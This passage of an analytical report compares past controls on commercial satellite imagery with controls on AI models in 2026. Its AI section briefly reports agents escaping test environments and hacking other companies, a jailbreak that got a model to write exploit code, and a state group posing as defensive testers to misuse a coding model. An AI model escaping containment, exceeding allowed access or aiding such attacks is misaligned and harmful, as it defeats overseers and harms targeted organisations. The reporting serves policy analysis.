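| Vantor | Limits on new orders and on sales from the archive | Almost certainly, given its policy on American bases |
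| Copernicus | 24-hour delay, adopted four days earlier | No, only open sea near Oman |
| Chinese companies | American sanctions on three companies, but no known limit on imaging | No |

The strike therefore doesn't show what Iran could have done during a complete American blackout. But if the officials are right, Iran could get recent pictures of an American base from a supplier beyond the reach of American licences and requests.

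The officials did not name the Chinese companies or accuse the Chinese government of direct involvement. The Jerusalem Post's *Chinese sources gave satelite imagery to Iran for strikes on US bases* reports that senior American officials raised the matter with their Chinese counterparts, who rejected the allegation and demanded evidence. The Trump administration was also cautious in public. A White House official told the Journal that no outside help had improved Iran's ability to hit American targets. Secretary of State Marco Rubio had earlier avoided saying whether China was giving Iran targeting data.

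Iran may not have needed the Chinese pictures to carry out the attack. Housing blocks stay in place for years, so it could have found their location in an old picture. Newer pictures could still have helped it choose between buildings. Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst, told the Journal that recent, detailed pictures could help Iran identify valuable targets and assess damage. Analysts and former officials thought the pictures were probably one of several sources, along with Iran's own satellites, human informants and Russia.

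### Protection or concealment

The security case for withholding pictures was strongest in March. American strikes had damaged Iran's radar and satellite systems, and many Iranian missiles missed important targets. Daily pictures from Planet could have helped Iran find aircraft and see where its missiles had landed. Even if Russia or China could also supply pictures, Iran might have waited longer for them or received fewer.

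Outsiders cannot easily tell whether Planet's restrictions made such a difference. Officials told The Wall Street Journal that Iran's accuracy seemed to improve over the summer. That period includes weeks when Planet was withholding nearly everything and weeks after it had reopened the archive. The improvement could have come from Chinese or Russian pictures, better weapons, or practice.

Sam Lair, who studies weapons at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, accepted the case for a delay but not for an indefinite hold. "A two-week delay solves the targeting problem," he told Columbia Journalism Review. By the formula, his claim holds for mobile launchers and ships, but less well for aircraft, which may still be at the same base two weeks later. A delay of two weeks, or even four months, is too short to protect buildings.

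Lair guessed that officials wanted the indefinite hold because open-source investigators had embarrassed them by publishing evidence about dead schoolgirls in Minab and dead American service members. Bill Greer of Common Space also doubted that protecting troops was the real reason. Vandermeersch recounts that one service member who gave CBS News pictures of damaged bases spoke of "major damage to our bases that hasn't been communicated to the American public". In November, Abdel-Ghani's headline presented concealment as the purpose of the restrictions.

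The evidence for concealment is circumstantial. Planet's backdating is consistent with it, because the policy withdrew pictures up to nearly four weeks old. The restrictions on Gaza and southern Lebanon are too, because pictures of those areas would reveal more about Israeli operations than about American bases. But the United States asked the EU only for a one-day delay over open sea, which could help protect ships but would do almost nothing to hide damage on land. The EU's Copernicus images are too coarse to show most damage at a base, however, so officials may have seen less to gain from restricting them more widely. They could also have wanted both concealment and protection. The agencies involved declined to comment or did not respond to Columbia Journalism Review, so their reasoning remains unknown.

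Kevin O'Connell, who used to run the Office of Space Commerce, questioned whether withholding pictures worked. According to Militarnyi, he said competitors, including Chinese ones, quickly offered pictures of the same places once American companies stopped supplying them. An enemy may therefore keep its access while journalists and aid groups lose theirs.

The war supports much of O'Connell's argument. Journalists found substitutes, though slowly and with gaps. Iran had its own satellites and, if American officials are right, Chinese suppliers willing to photograph the bases it asked about. The argument is weaker when it comes to how quickly and how often images are available. Reporters found no full replacement for Planet, and Iran may not have found one either. An American company can deny an attacker recent pictures of moving targets as long as the attacker lacks an equally frequent source.

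The House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence for a new plan to regulate satellite companies that work with the government. Ballinger and Toombs think the plan could give officials more influence over which pictures those companies sell. It would give them no direct power over the Chinese companies that the State Department accuses of supplying Iran.

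## What hostile users gained and how governments adapted

American officials worried about enemies using commercial satellite images decades before the accusations over Iran in 2026. In November 1993, when no company yet sold one-metre pictures, CIA director James Woolsey told senators that an enemy could combine such pictures with accurate positioning data to aim weapons. Michael Newlin of the State Department said at the same hearing that supplying satellites or images could upset the balance of power in a region, but could also calm it by letting neighbours check on each other (Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, *Commercial Imagery*, 1993). Woolsey's deputy, William Studeman, called the sale of sharp images a "double-edged sword", according to Aviation Week's *Studeman warns of perils of remote sensing commercialization*.

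### The early forecasts

The most specific warning came from Robert Davis, a senior Pentagon space official. In 1997 Air & Space Forces Magazine reported his scenario: someone in a remote place downloads a picture with exact coordinates and enters them into the autopilot of an armed Cessna, a small private plane. Davis spoke of a "poor man's cruise missile" and guaranteed that the threat would emerge soon.

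In 2017 Conflict Armament Research, a British group that traces weapons, reported that Houthi forces in Yemen had crashed drones into the radars of Patriot air-defence batteries, using coordinates from open sources. Anyone had been able to read such coordinates off Google Earth since 2005, so cheap guided aircraft were probably harder to get than satellite images.

Some forecasters expected surprise attacks to become impossible once everyone could watch everyone else. Dehqanzada and Florini (2000), in *Secrets for sale*, thought this was often true, but warned that a state could also use the images to find a neighbour's weak points. They added that a picture of troops massing at a border would not show whether the threat was a bluff.

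Russia's build-up around Ukraine supported both the hope and the second objection. Commercial satellites photographed the troops for months before the invasion, and the Middle East Forum's *The Glass Battlefield* concludes that large conventional operations can no longer achieve strategic surprise. But Russia had also massed troops in the spring of 2021 without invading, and several European governments doubted until the last days that it would attack.

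Smaller forces can still surprise an enemy, as Hamas did in October 2023 and Ukraine did when it invaded Russia's Kursk region in August 2024. In June 2025 Ukraine launched drones from lorries at bombers parked deep inside Russia. The attack resembled the kind of surprise some had feared from weaker states, but it is unclear how much Ukraine relied on commercial images to plan it.

Another fear was that a misread picture would start a crisis. Dehqanzada and Florini counted at least four serious media errors before 2000. In 1986 American television networks presented routine activity at a Soviet test site as a sign that nuclear testing was about to resume. In 1992 a newspaper printed, upside down and back to front, a picture of an Algerian "nuclear research complex" that was really an air base. In 1998 Newsweek used a picture more than five years old and mistook an animal pen in it for the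 site of an Indian nuclear explosion.

None of these errors did serious damage, and no international crisis is known to have started because an outsider misread a commercial image. Professional analysts' mistakes about Iraq before the 2003 invasion had far worse consequences.

Some observers expected little harm. SIGNAL's *We All Live in a See-All World*, written soon after the war in Afghanistan began, quotes Ann Florini as saying that people exaggerated the threat to American forces, because an enemy would need recent pictures and the skill to interpret them. Martin Faga, a former head of the National Reconnaissance Office, also expected little effect, because commanders had always had to deceive enemies who were watching them. *U.S. Commercial Remote Sensing Satellite Industry* (O'Connell, Baker and colleagues, 2001), written for the Commerce Department, examined the risk that the satellite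 companies themselves would fail.

### Attackers with satellite images

An attacker may have a satellite image without needing it. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American agencies removed maps and images from their websites. Baker, Lachman and colleagues (2004), in *America's Publicly Available Geospatial Information*, then developed a way to judge whether an attacker would need a given dataset. They asked whether it would be useful to an attacker, whether it was unique, and whether it was critical, meaning that the attack would be impossible without it.

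They applied this test to 629 federal datasets, chosen because they seemed likely to describe sensitive sites. At most 37 (fewer than 6 per cent) looked useful to an attacker. At most six (fewer than 1 per cent) were both useful and unique, and none was critical. An attacker could learn more by visiting the site, reading trade journals or talking to people who knew how such sites worked. The result applies less to military bases in a war zone, where an attacker can't easily observe the site up close.

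One of the earliest suspected hostile users was the Iraqi government. Dehqanzada and Florini cite some evidence that it used 10-metre SPOT images to plan attacks and assess damage during its war with Iran, and again before it invaded Kuwait in 1990.

Google Earth then made images available to groups with almost no money. According to *The Google Controversy*, a 2008 report by the American government's Open Source Center, the first footage of insurgents using Google Earth to plan attacks on American targets in Iraq dates from July 2006. That September, militants linked to al-Qaeda used it to plan an attack on oil facilities in Yemen. They set off four car bombs, but the attack failed.

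In January 2007 British soldiers raided homes in Basra, in southern Iraq, and found Google Earth print-outs of their own bases. *Terrorists 'use Google maps to hit UK troops'* (Harding, 2007) reports that the pictures showed tents, lavatory blocks and the places where soldiers parked lightly armoured Land Rovers. Someone had written a camp's latitude and longitude on the back of one set. An intelligence officer quoted in iTnews' *Google Earth used to target British troops* implied that only people planning attacks would have such pictures. But the same article mentions reports that traders were selling them openly in Basra's markets, so some buyers may just have been curious. None of the accounts links a print-out to a particular attack.

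In November 2008 ten gunmen from the Pakistani group Lashkar-e-Taiba killed 166 people in Mumbai. Indian investigators said the gunmen had studied their targets on Google Earth. They also had far better information from David Headley, an American who had filmed possible targets on five long trips to India and recorded landing places with a GPS receiver. Headley pleaded guilty in an American court in 2010. The gunmen could probably have carried out the attack without any satellite image.

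### Orders before Russian strikes

The most serious allegation before 2026 appeared in The Atlantic, which reported in 2024 that someone had often ordered new satellite images of Ukrainian sites shortly before Russian missiles hit them. According to the Kyiv Post, a satellite imagery specialist told the magazine that he had found more than 350 probable cases in the first year of the war. Ukraine's deputy defence minister believed that Russia was getting images through third parties.

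Molfar, a Ukrainian open-source intelligence company, then examined 321 Russian missile strikes from 2022. It found that customers had ordered images of the exact location a few days before 277 of them (86 per cent), according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Do Russians purchase Maxar and Planet images for striking Ukraine*.

The figure means little without a comparison. Ukraine, its allies, journalists and aid groups were all ordering images of the same war, often of the same power stations and air bases. A useful measure would be:

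strength of evidence = share of struck sites with orders ÷ share of similar unstruck sites with orders

If customers had also ordered images of 80 per cent of similar sites that Russia did not strike in the same weeks, the ratio would be 86 ÷ 80, or about 1.1, and the orders would be almost no evidence of a link to the strikes. If the share were 10 per cent, the ratio would be 8.6, and there would be strong reason for suspicion. Even then, some buyers may have expected a strike and wanted a picture from before it. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian insider suggests Russia’s precision strikes rely on US satellite imagery* reports that Jack O'Connor, an imagery intelligence expert, thought the pattern supported Ukraine's suspicions but did not prove that the orders led to the strikes.

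Maxar, now Vantor, said it stopped doing business with Russian entities in March 2022 and tightened its controls on images of Ukraine. Planet reviewed orders placed before strikes and found no evidence of misuse. But a seller may not know who the final buyer is. Euromaidan Press' *Cooperation between Russia and satellite imagery providers is possible despite sanctions* (2024) reports Molfar's finding that the orders came through marketplaces and resellers. Molfar also said its own experiment showed that Russians could still find willing intermediaries.

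Stricter checks by American companies might not have stopped the sales. Molfar named eight image sellers, including companies in China, South Korea and Israel. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Satellite cos. sell images of Ukrainian locations later targeted by Russian missiles* (2024) reports that none replied to questions. Russia also has its own satellites, although Ukraine's armed forces say their capabilities are limited. If that is true, commercial images would have been more useful to Russia than they were to the Mumbai gunmen.

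| Case | Evidence that the attackers had images | Other likely sources | Evidence that they needed the images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, up to 1990 | Some, unconfirmed | Aircraft, agents | None known |
| Yemen, 2006 | Press reports | Watching the site | None known |
| Basra, 2007 | Strong, though from unnamed officers | Informants, watching from outside | Weak, but the inside of a base was hard to see |
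| Mumbai, 2008 | Fairly strong | Headley's visits and videos | None known |
| Ukraine, 2022 | Circumstantial | Russian satellites, drones, agents | Unclear |

### Hiding from satellites

A satellite's orbit is predictable, so people on the ground can work while it is not overhead. India did this before its nuclear tests in May 1998. Engineers worked mostly at night and put their equipment back in the same places before morning. American intelligence, which had far better satellites than any company, missed the preparations.

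More satellites leave less time to work unseen. If satellites pass at even intervals, the longest gap between them is:

longest gap in hours = 24 ÷ passes per day

If satellite passes were evenly spaced, increasing them from two to 12 a day would cut the time for outdoor work between passes from 12 hours to two. In practice, optical satellites mostly pass in the late morning and early afternoon, when the light is good, so working at night is still fairly safe unless a radar satellite passes. Many satellites can also take images to the side, which makes it harder to know when a site is in view, as Issues in Science and Technology pointed out in 1999.

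According to the same article, American officials also worried that countries that had not bothered to hide from spy satellites would start hiding once their neighbours could buy pictures, and that American intelligence would then see less. Nobody outside government can tell how much American intelligence has lost. Concealment can also backfire, as when the domes that covered China's new missile silos during construction showed Decker Eveleth where to look.

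Armies have long used decoys. In August 2022 Ukrainian officials told The Washington Post that wooden copies of American rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles in a few weeks. Russian drones had spotted those decoys, but a convincing copy could also fool someone looking at a satellite image. Ukraine also spread out its aircraft and mobile air defences shortly before the 2022 invasion, and many survived the first strikes. Dispersed forces are harder to support, because each extra site needs fuel, guards and mechanics.

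Wilson (2021) expects growing transparency to make states with nuclear weapons conceal their systems in new ways or build spare ones, which is expensive. Wilson also suggests that this transparency could discourage other states from seeking nuclear weapons.

### Blurred maps, phones and fitness trackers

Governments also tried to remove pictures from public maps. The Open Source Center reports that after the Basra raids, Google replaced its images of the bases with prewar ones. Google later obscured British sites including the submarine base at Faslane, in Scotland. China set up a group to look for sensitive places on online maps and ask Google to change them. Bahrain blocked Google Earth for three days in 2006, possibly to hide the estates of its richest families. Activists responded by circulating annotated screenshots of the estates.

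Blurring sensitive sites on a map can reveal where they are. In 2018 Matt Korda, who later helped find the Chinese silos near Hami, noticed that the Russian map service Yandex had blurred more than 300 sites in Israel and Turkey. Users could find places those countries wanted to hide by looking for the blurs, then see many of them clearly on other services. In 2006 a Chinese military writer argued that trying to suppress Google Earth was pointless, and recommended better camouflage and paying attention to when satellites pass overhead.

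Soldiers gave away other secrets themselves. In November 2017 Strava, an American company whose app records runs and bicycle rides, published a world map of its users' activity. Two months later Nathan Ruser, an Australian student, pointed out that the map showed military bases. In parts of Syria and Afghanistan almost nobody used the app except foreign soldiers, whose jogging routes appeared as bright lines on a dark background. Satellite images could already show a base's buildings, but Strava's map also showed where people moved and which sites were in use.

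In August 2018 the Pentagon banned personnel in operational areas from using location features on phones, watches and fitness trackers unless a commander approved. Russia passed a law in 2019 banning soldiers from carrying smartphones on duty, after journalists had repeatedly used soldiers' posts to trace Russian units.

Such rules are hard to enforce. On 1 January 2023 Ukrainian rockets hit a building full of Russian soldiers in Makiivka, in occupied eastern Ukraine. Russia's defence ministry counted 89 dead and said the main cause was that soldiers had used their phones despite the ban. That explanation also drew blame away from the commanders who had housed so many men in one building.

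### How governments gained

Governments could show commercial pictures to anyone without revealing what their own satellites could do. In 1987 West German intelligence used SPOT images to publicise the construction of a chemical weapons plant at Rabta, in Libya. A Pentagon spokesman told SIGNAL magazine that allies could receive commercial images without concern about protecting sources. Commercial images were also easier to give to soldiers. During the 1991 Gulf War the American military had trouble getting secret satellite photographs to commanders in the field, so the Air Force later developed portable ground stations that received SPOT images directly.

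The clearest public example came before Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. American officials were warning of an attack but would not publish most of their intelligence. Commercial images let journalists and other governments confirm the Russian troop build-up themselves. When Russia announced in mid-February that some units were going home, new pictures showed others still arriving or moving closer to the border. Maxar's *The Game-Changing Role of Commercial Satellite Imagery and Analytics in Ukraine* quotes the military scholar Thomas Hammes as saying that such images made disinformation campaigns less likely to succeed. Maxar had an interest in promoting that view. The pictures did make the build-up hard to deny, but they did not prevent the invasion.

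Ukraine gained a satellite imagery capability it had never paid to build. Before the war, its officials preferred to spend money on more "down-to-earth" needs, but they came to see satellite images as critical on the battlefield and for documenting atrocities, according to The Space Review.

American agencies took longer to adopt commercial images than they had planned. O'Connell and colleagues describe a 1999 strategy to spend $1 billion over six years, which soon ran short of money. By 2015, an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told Trajectory that commercial images had gone from an unusual source to part of everyday work. Companies now sell other kinds of data. CSIS's *Commercial Space Remote Sensing and Its Role in National Security* describes satellites that map radio signals and can quickly locate jammers.

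The agencies also reorganised their open-source work. In 2005 the United States turned its old foreign broadcast service into the Open Source Center, which became part of a new CIA directorate ten years later. In March 2024 the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence published a joint strategy for 2024 to 2026 that called OSINT the "INT of first resort", meaning the kind of intelligence to try first. It set four goals:

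- coordinate purchases of data and share them more widely;
- manage collection jointly, so that agencies know what others already have;
- adopt new tools, including AI;
- train specialists and agree on professional standards.

The first two goals suggest that agencies had been buying or collecting the same material separately. In 2025 the House Intelligence Committee created a subcommittee for open-source intelligence. But this political support did not guarantee money for commercial satellite images. The Trump administration considered cutting the budget for them the same year.

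### Weighing benefit and harm

Most early studies expected the benefits to outweigh the harms. In *Commercial Observation Satellites*, Baker, O'Connell and Williamson called the effects on world affairs highly uncertain but thought greater transparency would probably bring significant benefits. The public record up to 2025 mostly supports that expectation. The known terrorist cases involved free images that were often years old, and the attackers had other ways to learn about their targets. Governments, courts and journalists used commercial images to establish facts they could not easily have established otherwise.

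But that record probably understates the harm. Investigators learned of the Basra prints only because soldiers raided the right houses, and an army that buys images through a reseller has no reason to admit it. The burdens of concealment are mostly secret, and so are any attacks that governments called off because they knew others were watching. Good Authority's *Commercial satellites, not U.S. intelligence, revealed China's missile program* points out that private groups, rather than leaders in Washington or Beijing, decided when the public would learn about China's silos. Such exposure can be a benefit, but leaders who can no longer handle a discovery quietly may feel pressure to respond more aggressively.

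Russian missiles have done far more damage in Ukraine than the attackers in Basra or Mumbai could, so if commercial satellite images improved Russian targeting even slightly, the added harm could outweigh that of all the earlier cases. Ukraine also depends on images from some of the companies it suspects of having supplied Russia indirectly. To find out how much any such sales hurt Ukraine, investigators would need to trace the orders to their final buyers, but the records are scattered among sellers and resellers in several countries.

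## Controls on AI models compared with controls on imagery

By late 2026 each main control on satellite imagery had a rough counterpart for AI models. Most of them apply to *hosted models*, which run on servers that the developer or its partners control. They have much less effect on *open-weight models*, which anyone with enough hardware can download and run.

*GPS and the Limits of Control* (Porteous and Kaplan, 2026) compares AI controls with an American limit on GPS, another satellite technology. The table extends the comparison to imagery. It matches controls by how they work, but matched controls may not have the same results.

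| Imagery control | Result for imagery | Nearest AI control | Main weakness of the AI control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences and tiers | Bound American operators while foreign supply grew | EU AI Act; California, New York and Illinois laws | Developers mostly have to disclose, not ask permission |
| Resolution limits | Held back some products for years, then became outdated | Thresholds of computing power or dangerous ability | Computing power is a poor guide to ability, and the American ability test is voluntary |
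| Orders to stop imaging | No known use | American export order of June 2026; EU power to restrict a model | Uncertain American legal basis; similar models stay on sale |
| Managed access | Sellers could screen buyers but not trace every resale | Anthropic's Fable and Mythos | Users can disguise their purpose or go elsewhere |
| Exclusive purchase and customer pressure | Worked in 2001 with one seller; Planet complied in 2026 | Contracts, blacklisting and requests to delay a release | AI companies depend less on government money |
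| Export controls on satellite parts | Canada turned to an Italian supplier | Chip export rules | Smuggling, and renting chips abroad |

### Duties to disclose

An American company needs a licence to operate an imaging satellite. Neither the European Union nor the United States generally requires a licence to train or release an AI model. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) suggested that licensing might become justified if models posed severe enough risks to public safety. The paper also considered licences to develop models, because someone could steal or leak a model before its release.

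Lawmakers have mostly required disclosure instead. The EU's AI Act goes furthest. Developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, must document how they built their models and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models must also test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, but they don't need the European Commission's approval to release a model.

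The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can evaluate a model, restrict its access to the European market and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €30 billion could face a fine of up to €900 million.

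The first test of these powers concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American AI companies. Both disclosed that their AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other companies. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how OpenAI models running with reduced safeguards reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies to its questions, and formal investigations could open that month (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Some lawyers argue that an exemption for research puts such tests outside the law (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The dispute matters because a model can do harm before its developer sells it.

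American states have passed narrower laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to report incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law also takes effect at the start of 2027. It will be the first in any state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These laws may not all last in their present form, because a bipartisan draft in Congress, described by the law firm Pillsbury in June, would temporarily override some state AI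 laws.

The history of imagery controls suggests that disclosure could be useful even if it doesn't slow anyone down. Outsiders can't judge whether NOAA's unpublished licence conditions protected anything. Published safety frameworks and audits should leave a better record of AI controls, provided companies report honestly.

The AI Act, unlike American imaging licences, also binds foreign companies that offer a model in Europe, so a developer can't escape its rules by moving abroad unless it also stops offering its model in Europe. The AI laws also don't lift any duty when a foreign competitor catches up, whereas NOAA's tiers do. Keeping a disclosure duty in place makes sense, because an incident report is still informative when a competitor has an equally capable model, but keeping a ban on sales would be harder to defend.

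### Thresholds of computing power and ability

Regulators need a way to decide which models deserve extra scrutiny. The most common measure is *training compute*, the number of calculations a computer performs to train a model. For most language models, a good approximation is:

training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

As adopted in 2024, the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. California set its threshold at 10^26.

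Suppose a company trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. That takes 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 calculations, just below the European threshold. Training it on 17 trillion tokens would take 1.02 × 10^25, just above the threshold, but would hardly make the model more dangerous.

Pixel size largely determines what a customer can see in an image, but the compute used to train a model is a less direct measure of what the model can do. Developers also keep finding ways to get more from the same compute. If the compute needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that took 3 × 10^25 calculations to train in 2024 would take about 3.3 × 10^24 in 2026. A developer could then reach the ability that worried lawmakers while staying under the European threshold.

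A fixed threshold also covers more models as computing gets cheaper. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that it would eventually reach small firms that might not be able to comply, and suggests regulating the leading companies instead of individual models. New York's revenue test partly takes this approach by exempting small companies, but it would also exempt one that had a dangerous model.

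American limits on satellite image resolution became outdated too, and officials took 22 years to relax the one on images of Israel. Compute thresholds for AI models will probably need revising much more often, because AI methods change faster than telescopes do. A lower threshold would also cover more harmless models, so revising it can't fully solve the problem.

The US government is trying a more direct measure. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The agencies also set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", according to the law firm McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. Developers can voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to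 a model before its release, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026).

This resembles NOAA's practice of judging a satellite by what its images can show. But a resolution limit stopped companies from selling sharper images, while a developer whose model scores above the new threshold can still release it. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes that the order expressly disclaims any power to create licences or require approval in advance. Keeping the test secret may stop developers from training models to score below the threshold, but it also stops outsiders from checking whether the threshold makes sense.

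### The order to withdraw Fable and Mythos

Ten days after President Trump signed that order, the Commerce Department required a licence anyway. On 9 June Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had much stronger safeguards. On 12 June Anthropic received a letter ordering it to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including its own employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so within hours it cut off everyone's access to both models.

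The government acted after researchers at Amazon found a *jailbreak*, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. They used it to get Fable to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) calls the flaws minor and already known.

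Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company later tested could write the same exploit code, including several of its own older models and China's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, the order failed the test that NOAA applies to satellites, because a foreign company already offered the ability that worried the government. According to S&P Global, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export office, told members of Congress that the decision rested on the government's own assessment of the risks.

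On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. Fable returned the next day. Outsiders can't tell whether the order prevented any attacks in those 18 days.

The shutter control procedure is much more careful, and directs officials to limit an order's scope and duration as much as possible. The letter to Anthropic gave no details of the danger. It also covered every foreigner in the world, although one of the rules it cited concerns military intelligence in a defined group of countries.

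The legal basis was also doubtful. Satellite companies accept when they take their licences that they may be ordered to stop, but Anthropic had no such licence. The Commerce Department relied on export law, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that answering a foreigner's question amounts to exporting the model. The user never receives the model's *weights*, the numbers needed to run a copy. The government could reply that a rival might train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. But export rules don't treat giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

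Unlike shutter control, the order against Anthropic has been challenged in court. Someone sued within 11 days, arguing among other things that the law protects the models as "informational materials". *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes that the government could constitutionally require approval for AI models, much as it does for aircraft and medicines. That argument assumes an established approval process, which the June letter bypassed. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, but under a law with clear and fair procedures. The EU's power to restrict a model comes closer to this because it is based on a statute that companies could read in advance.

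Woodward and Rogoyski report that the order also cut off businesses and government users in allied countries without warning. They recommend that smaller states negotiate guaranteed access, run models on their own servers and keep open-weight models as a backup. States showed more interest in owning satellites after Ukraine lost access to American images in 2025, but a leading AI model is much harder to acquire than a satellite. The cost of training the best models has grown by a factor of two to three and a half each year, and the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power for the most advanced models.

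### One model in two forms

Anthropic has kept the division between Fable and Mythos. In November 2026 it released version 5.2 of both, which again share an underlying model. Anyone can pay to use Fable. Organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research can apply for Mythos or for looser safeguards on other models.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes safeguards in which smaller AI systems called classifiers screen each request. If a request seems to involve dangerous work in cybersecurity or biology, an older and less capable model answers it instead. Anthropic also normally keeps Fable users' data for 30 days to look for patterns of misuse.

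Germany's imagery control is the closest to the controls on Fable and Mythos. Under it, sellers consider both the picture and the buyer. Similarly, Fable's classifiers check the request, and the application process for Mythos checks the customer.

The safeguards seem to hinder most scientific work only slightly. On one test of scientific tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 per cent and Mythos 75.3. The safeguards can hinder programmers more, because Anthropic deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless. If one request in 10,000 were malicious and the classifier wrongly blocked 2 per cent of the rest, it would block about 200 harmless requests for each malicious one.

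GPS shows how users can get round a control that degrades a product instead of withholding it. Until 2000 the US government added errors to the civilian signal, which was accurate to about 100 metres, compared with 16 for the military service. Receivers near one another had almost the same errors, so engineers could put a receiver at a known location, measure its error and broadcast a correction to the others. In 1995 the Federal Aviation Administration awarded a $475 million contract for a system that would correct the errors the Pentagon was adding. The encryption that withheld the military signal from civilians was much harder to get round.

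Porteous and Kaplan compare Fable's safeguards to the errors the Pentagon once added to civilian GPS signals, because both restrict access to an ability that the system still has. In the long run they favour refusing service to identified bad actors, verifying customers' identities and monitoring how customers use a model. They admit that the comparison has limits, since the government ran GPS, while more than a dozen AI developers are not far behind the leaders. Anthropic can also repair its safeguards faster than the Pentagon could redesign a satellite signal. It trained and released the filter against the Amazon jailbreak in less than three weeks.

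Customer screening can fail because AI users can hide who they are or what they want, as Russian buyers of satellite images may have done. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group that had told the company's coding model that the work was defensive security testing. The group used the model against about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. Anthropic could see what the group was doing because the model ran on its servers, whereas a satellite company rarely learns what a customer does with a picture.

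Managed access also protects less once others offer the same abilities. In July 2026 British and American government testers ran the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 through a simulated attack on a company network. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest hosted models succeeded six or seven times. Restricting the best models therefore still mattered, but hostile users already had an alternative that sometimes worked. Such restrictions can also be short. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic opened a Mythos-class model to the public, with safeguards, less than three months after deciding that only a handful of organisations should have one.

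### Governments as customers

In 2001 the US government kept pictures of Afghanistan off the market by paying the only seller. No government is publicly known to have bought exclusive use of a leading AI model. A government that did so would have to replace the developer's income from every other customer, and those customers could switch to a rival model.

The US government has instead tried to influence developers through contracts. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. It later came into dispute with Anthropic, which refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the Pentagon tried to label the company a "supply chain risk", which Rozenshtein calls legally dubious. Anthropic was still fighting the blacklisting in court that June.

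Such a dispute was less of a financial risk for Anthropic than it would be for a satellite company that depends on government orders. A $200 million contract matters less to a company that said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people.

Governments can still limit access by asking companies to restrict it. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners in late June 2026 at the government's request. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the company told the government who the partners were and expected a wider release within weeks. Planet had agreed to a similar request that April and withheld its images of the Middle East indefinitely.

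OpenAI received its request while Anthropic's models were still under export controls, so it had reason to think that the government might turn a request into an order, regardless of the value of its contracts. The same threat makes it hard to interpret the promises Anthropic made on the day the controls ended. The company offered the government earlier access to new models, staff to work on shared priorities and computing power for research. Some of this continued work that had begun before the dispute, so the order may not be the only reason for the offers.

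### Chip exports

The US government also restricts the chips that developers need to train and run models. Its latest rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes two main changes:

- Data centres need a licence to use advanced AI chips if they provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under an American arms embargo, or to those companies' subsidiaries.
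- Exporters need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that buyers there will pass them on. Qualifying American companies are exempt.

The first change deals with a loophole that let Chinese companies rent time in other countries on restricted chips they couldn't buy. The US government can regulate a data centre in Malaysia because its rules still apply to the chips when they are abroad.

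The older rules had let many restricted chips through. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that restricted Nvidia chips together needing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power had reached China. That would be roughly 750,000 to a million chips if each needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling.

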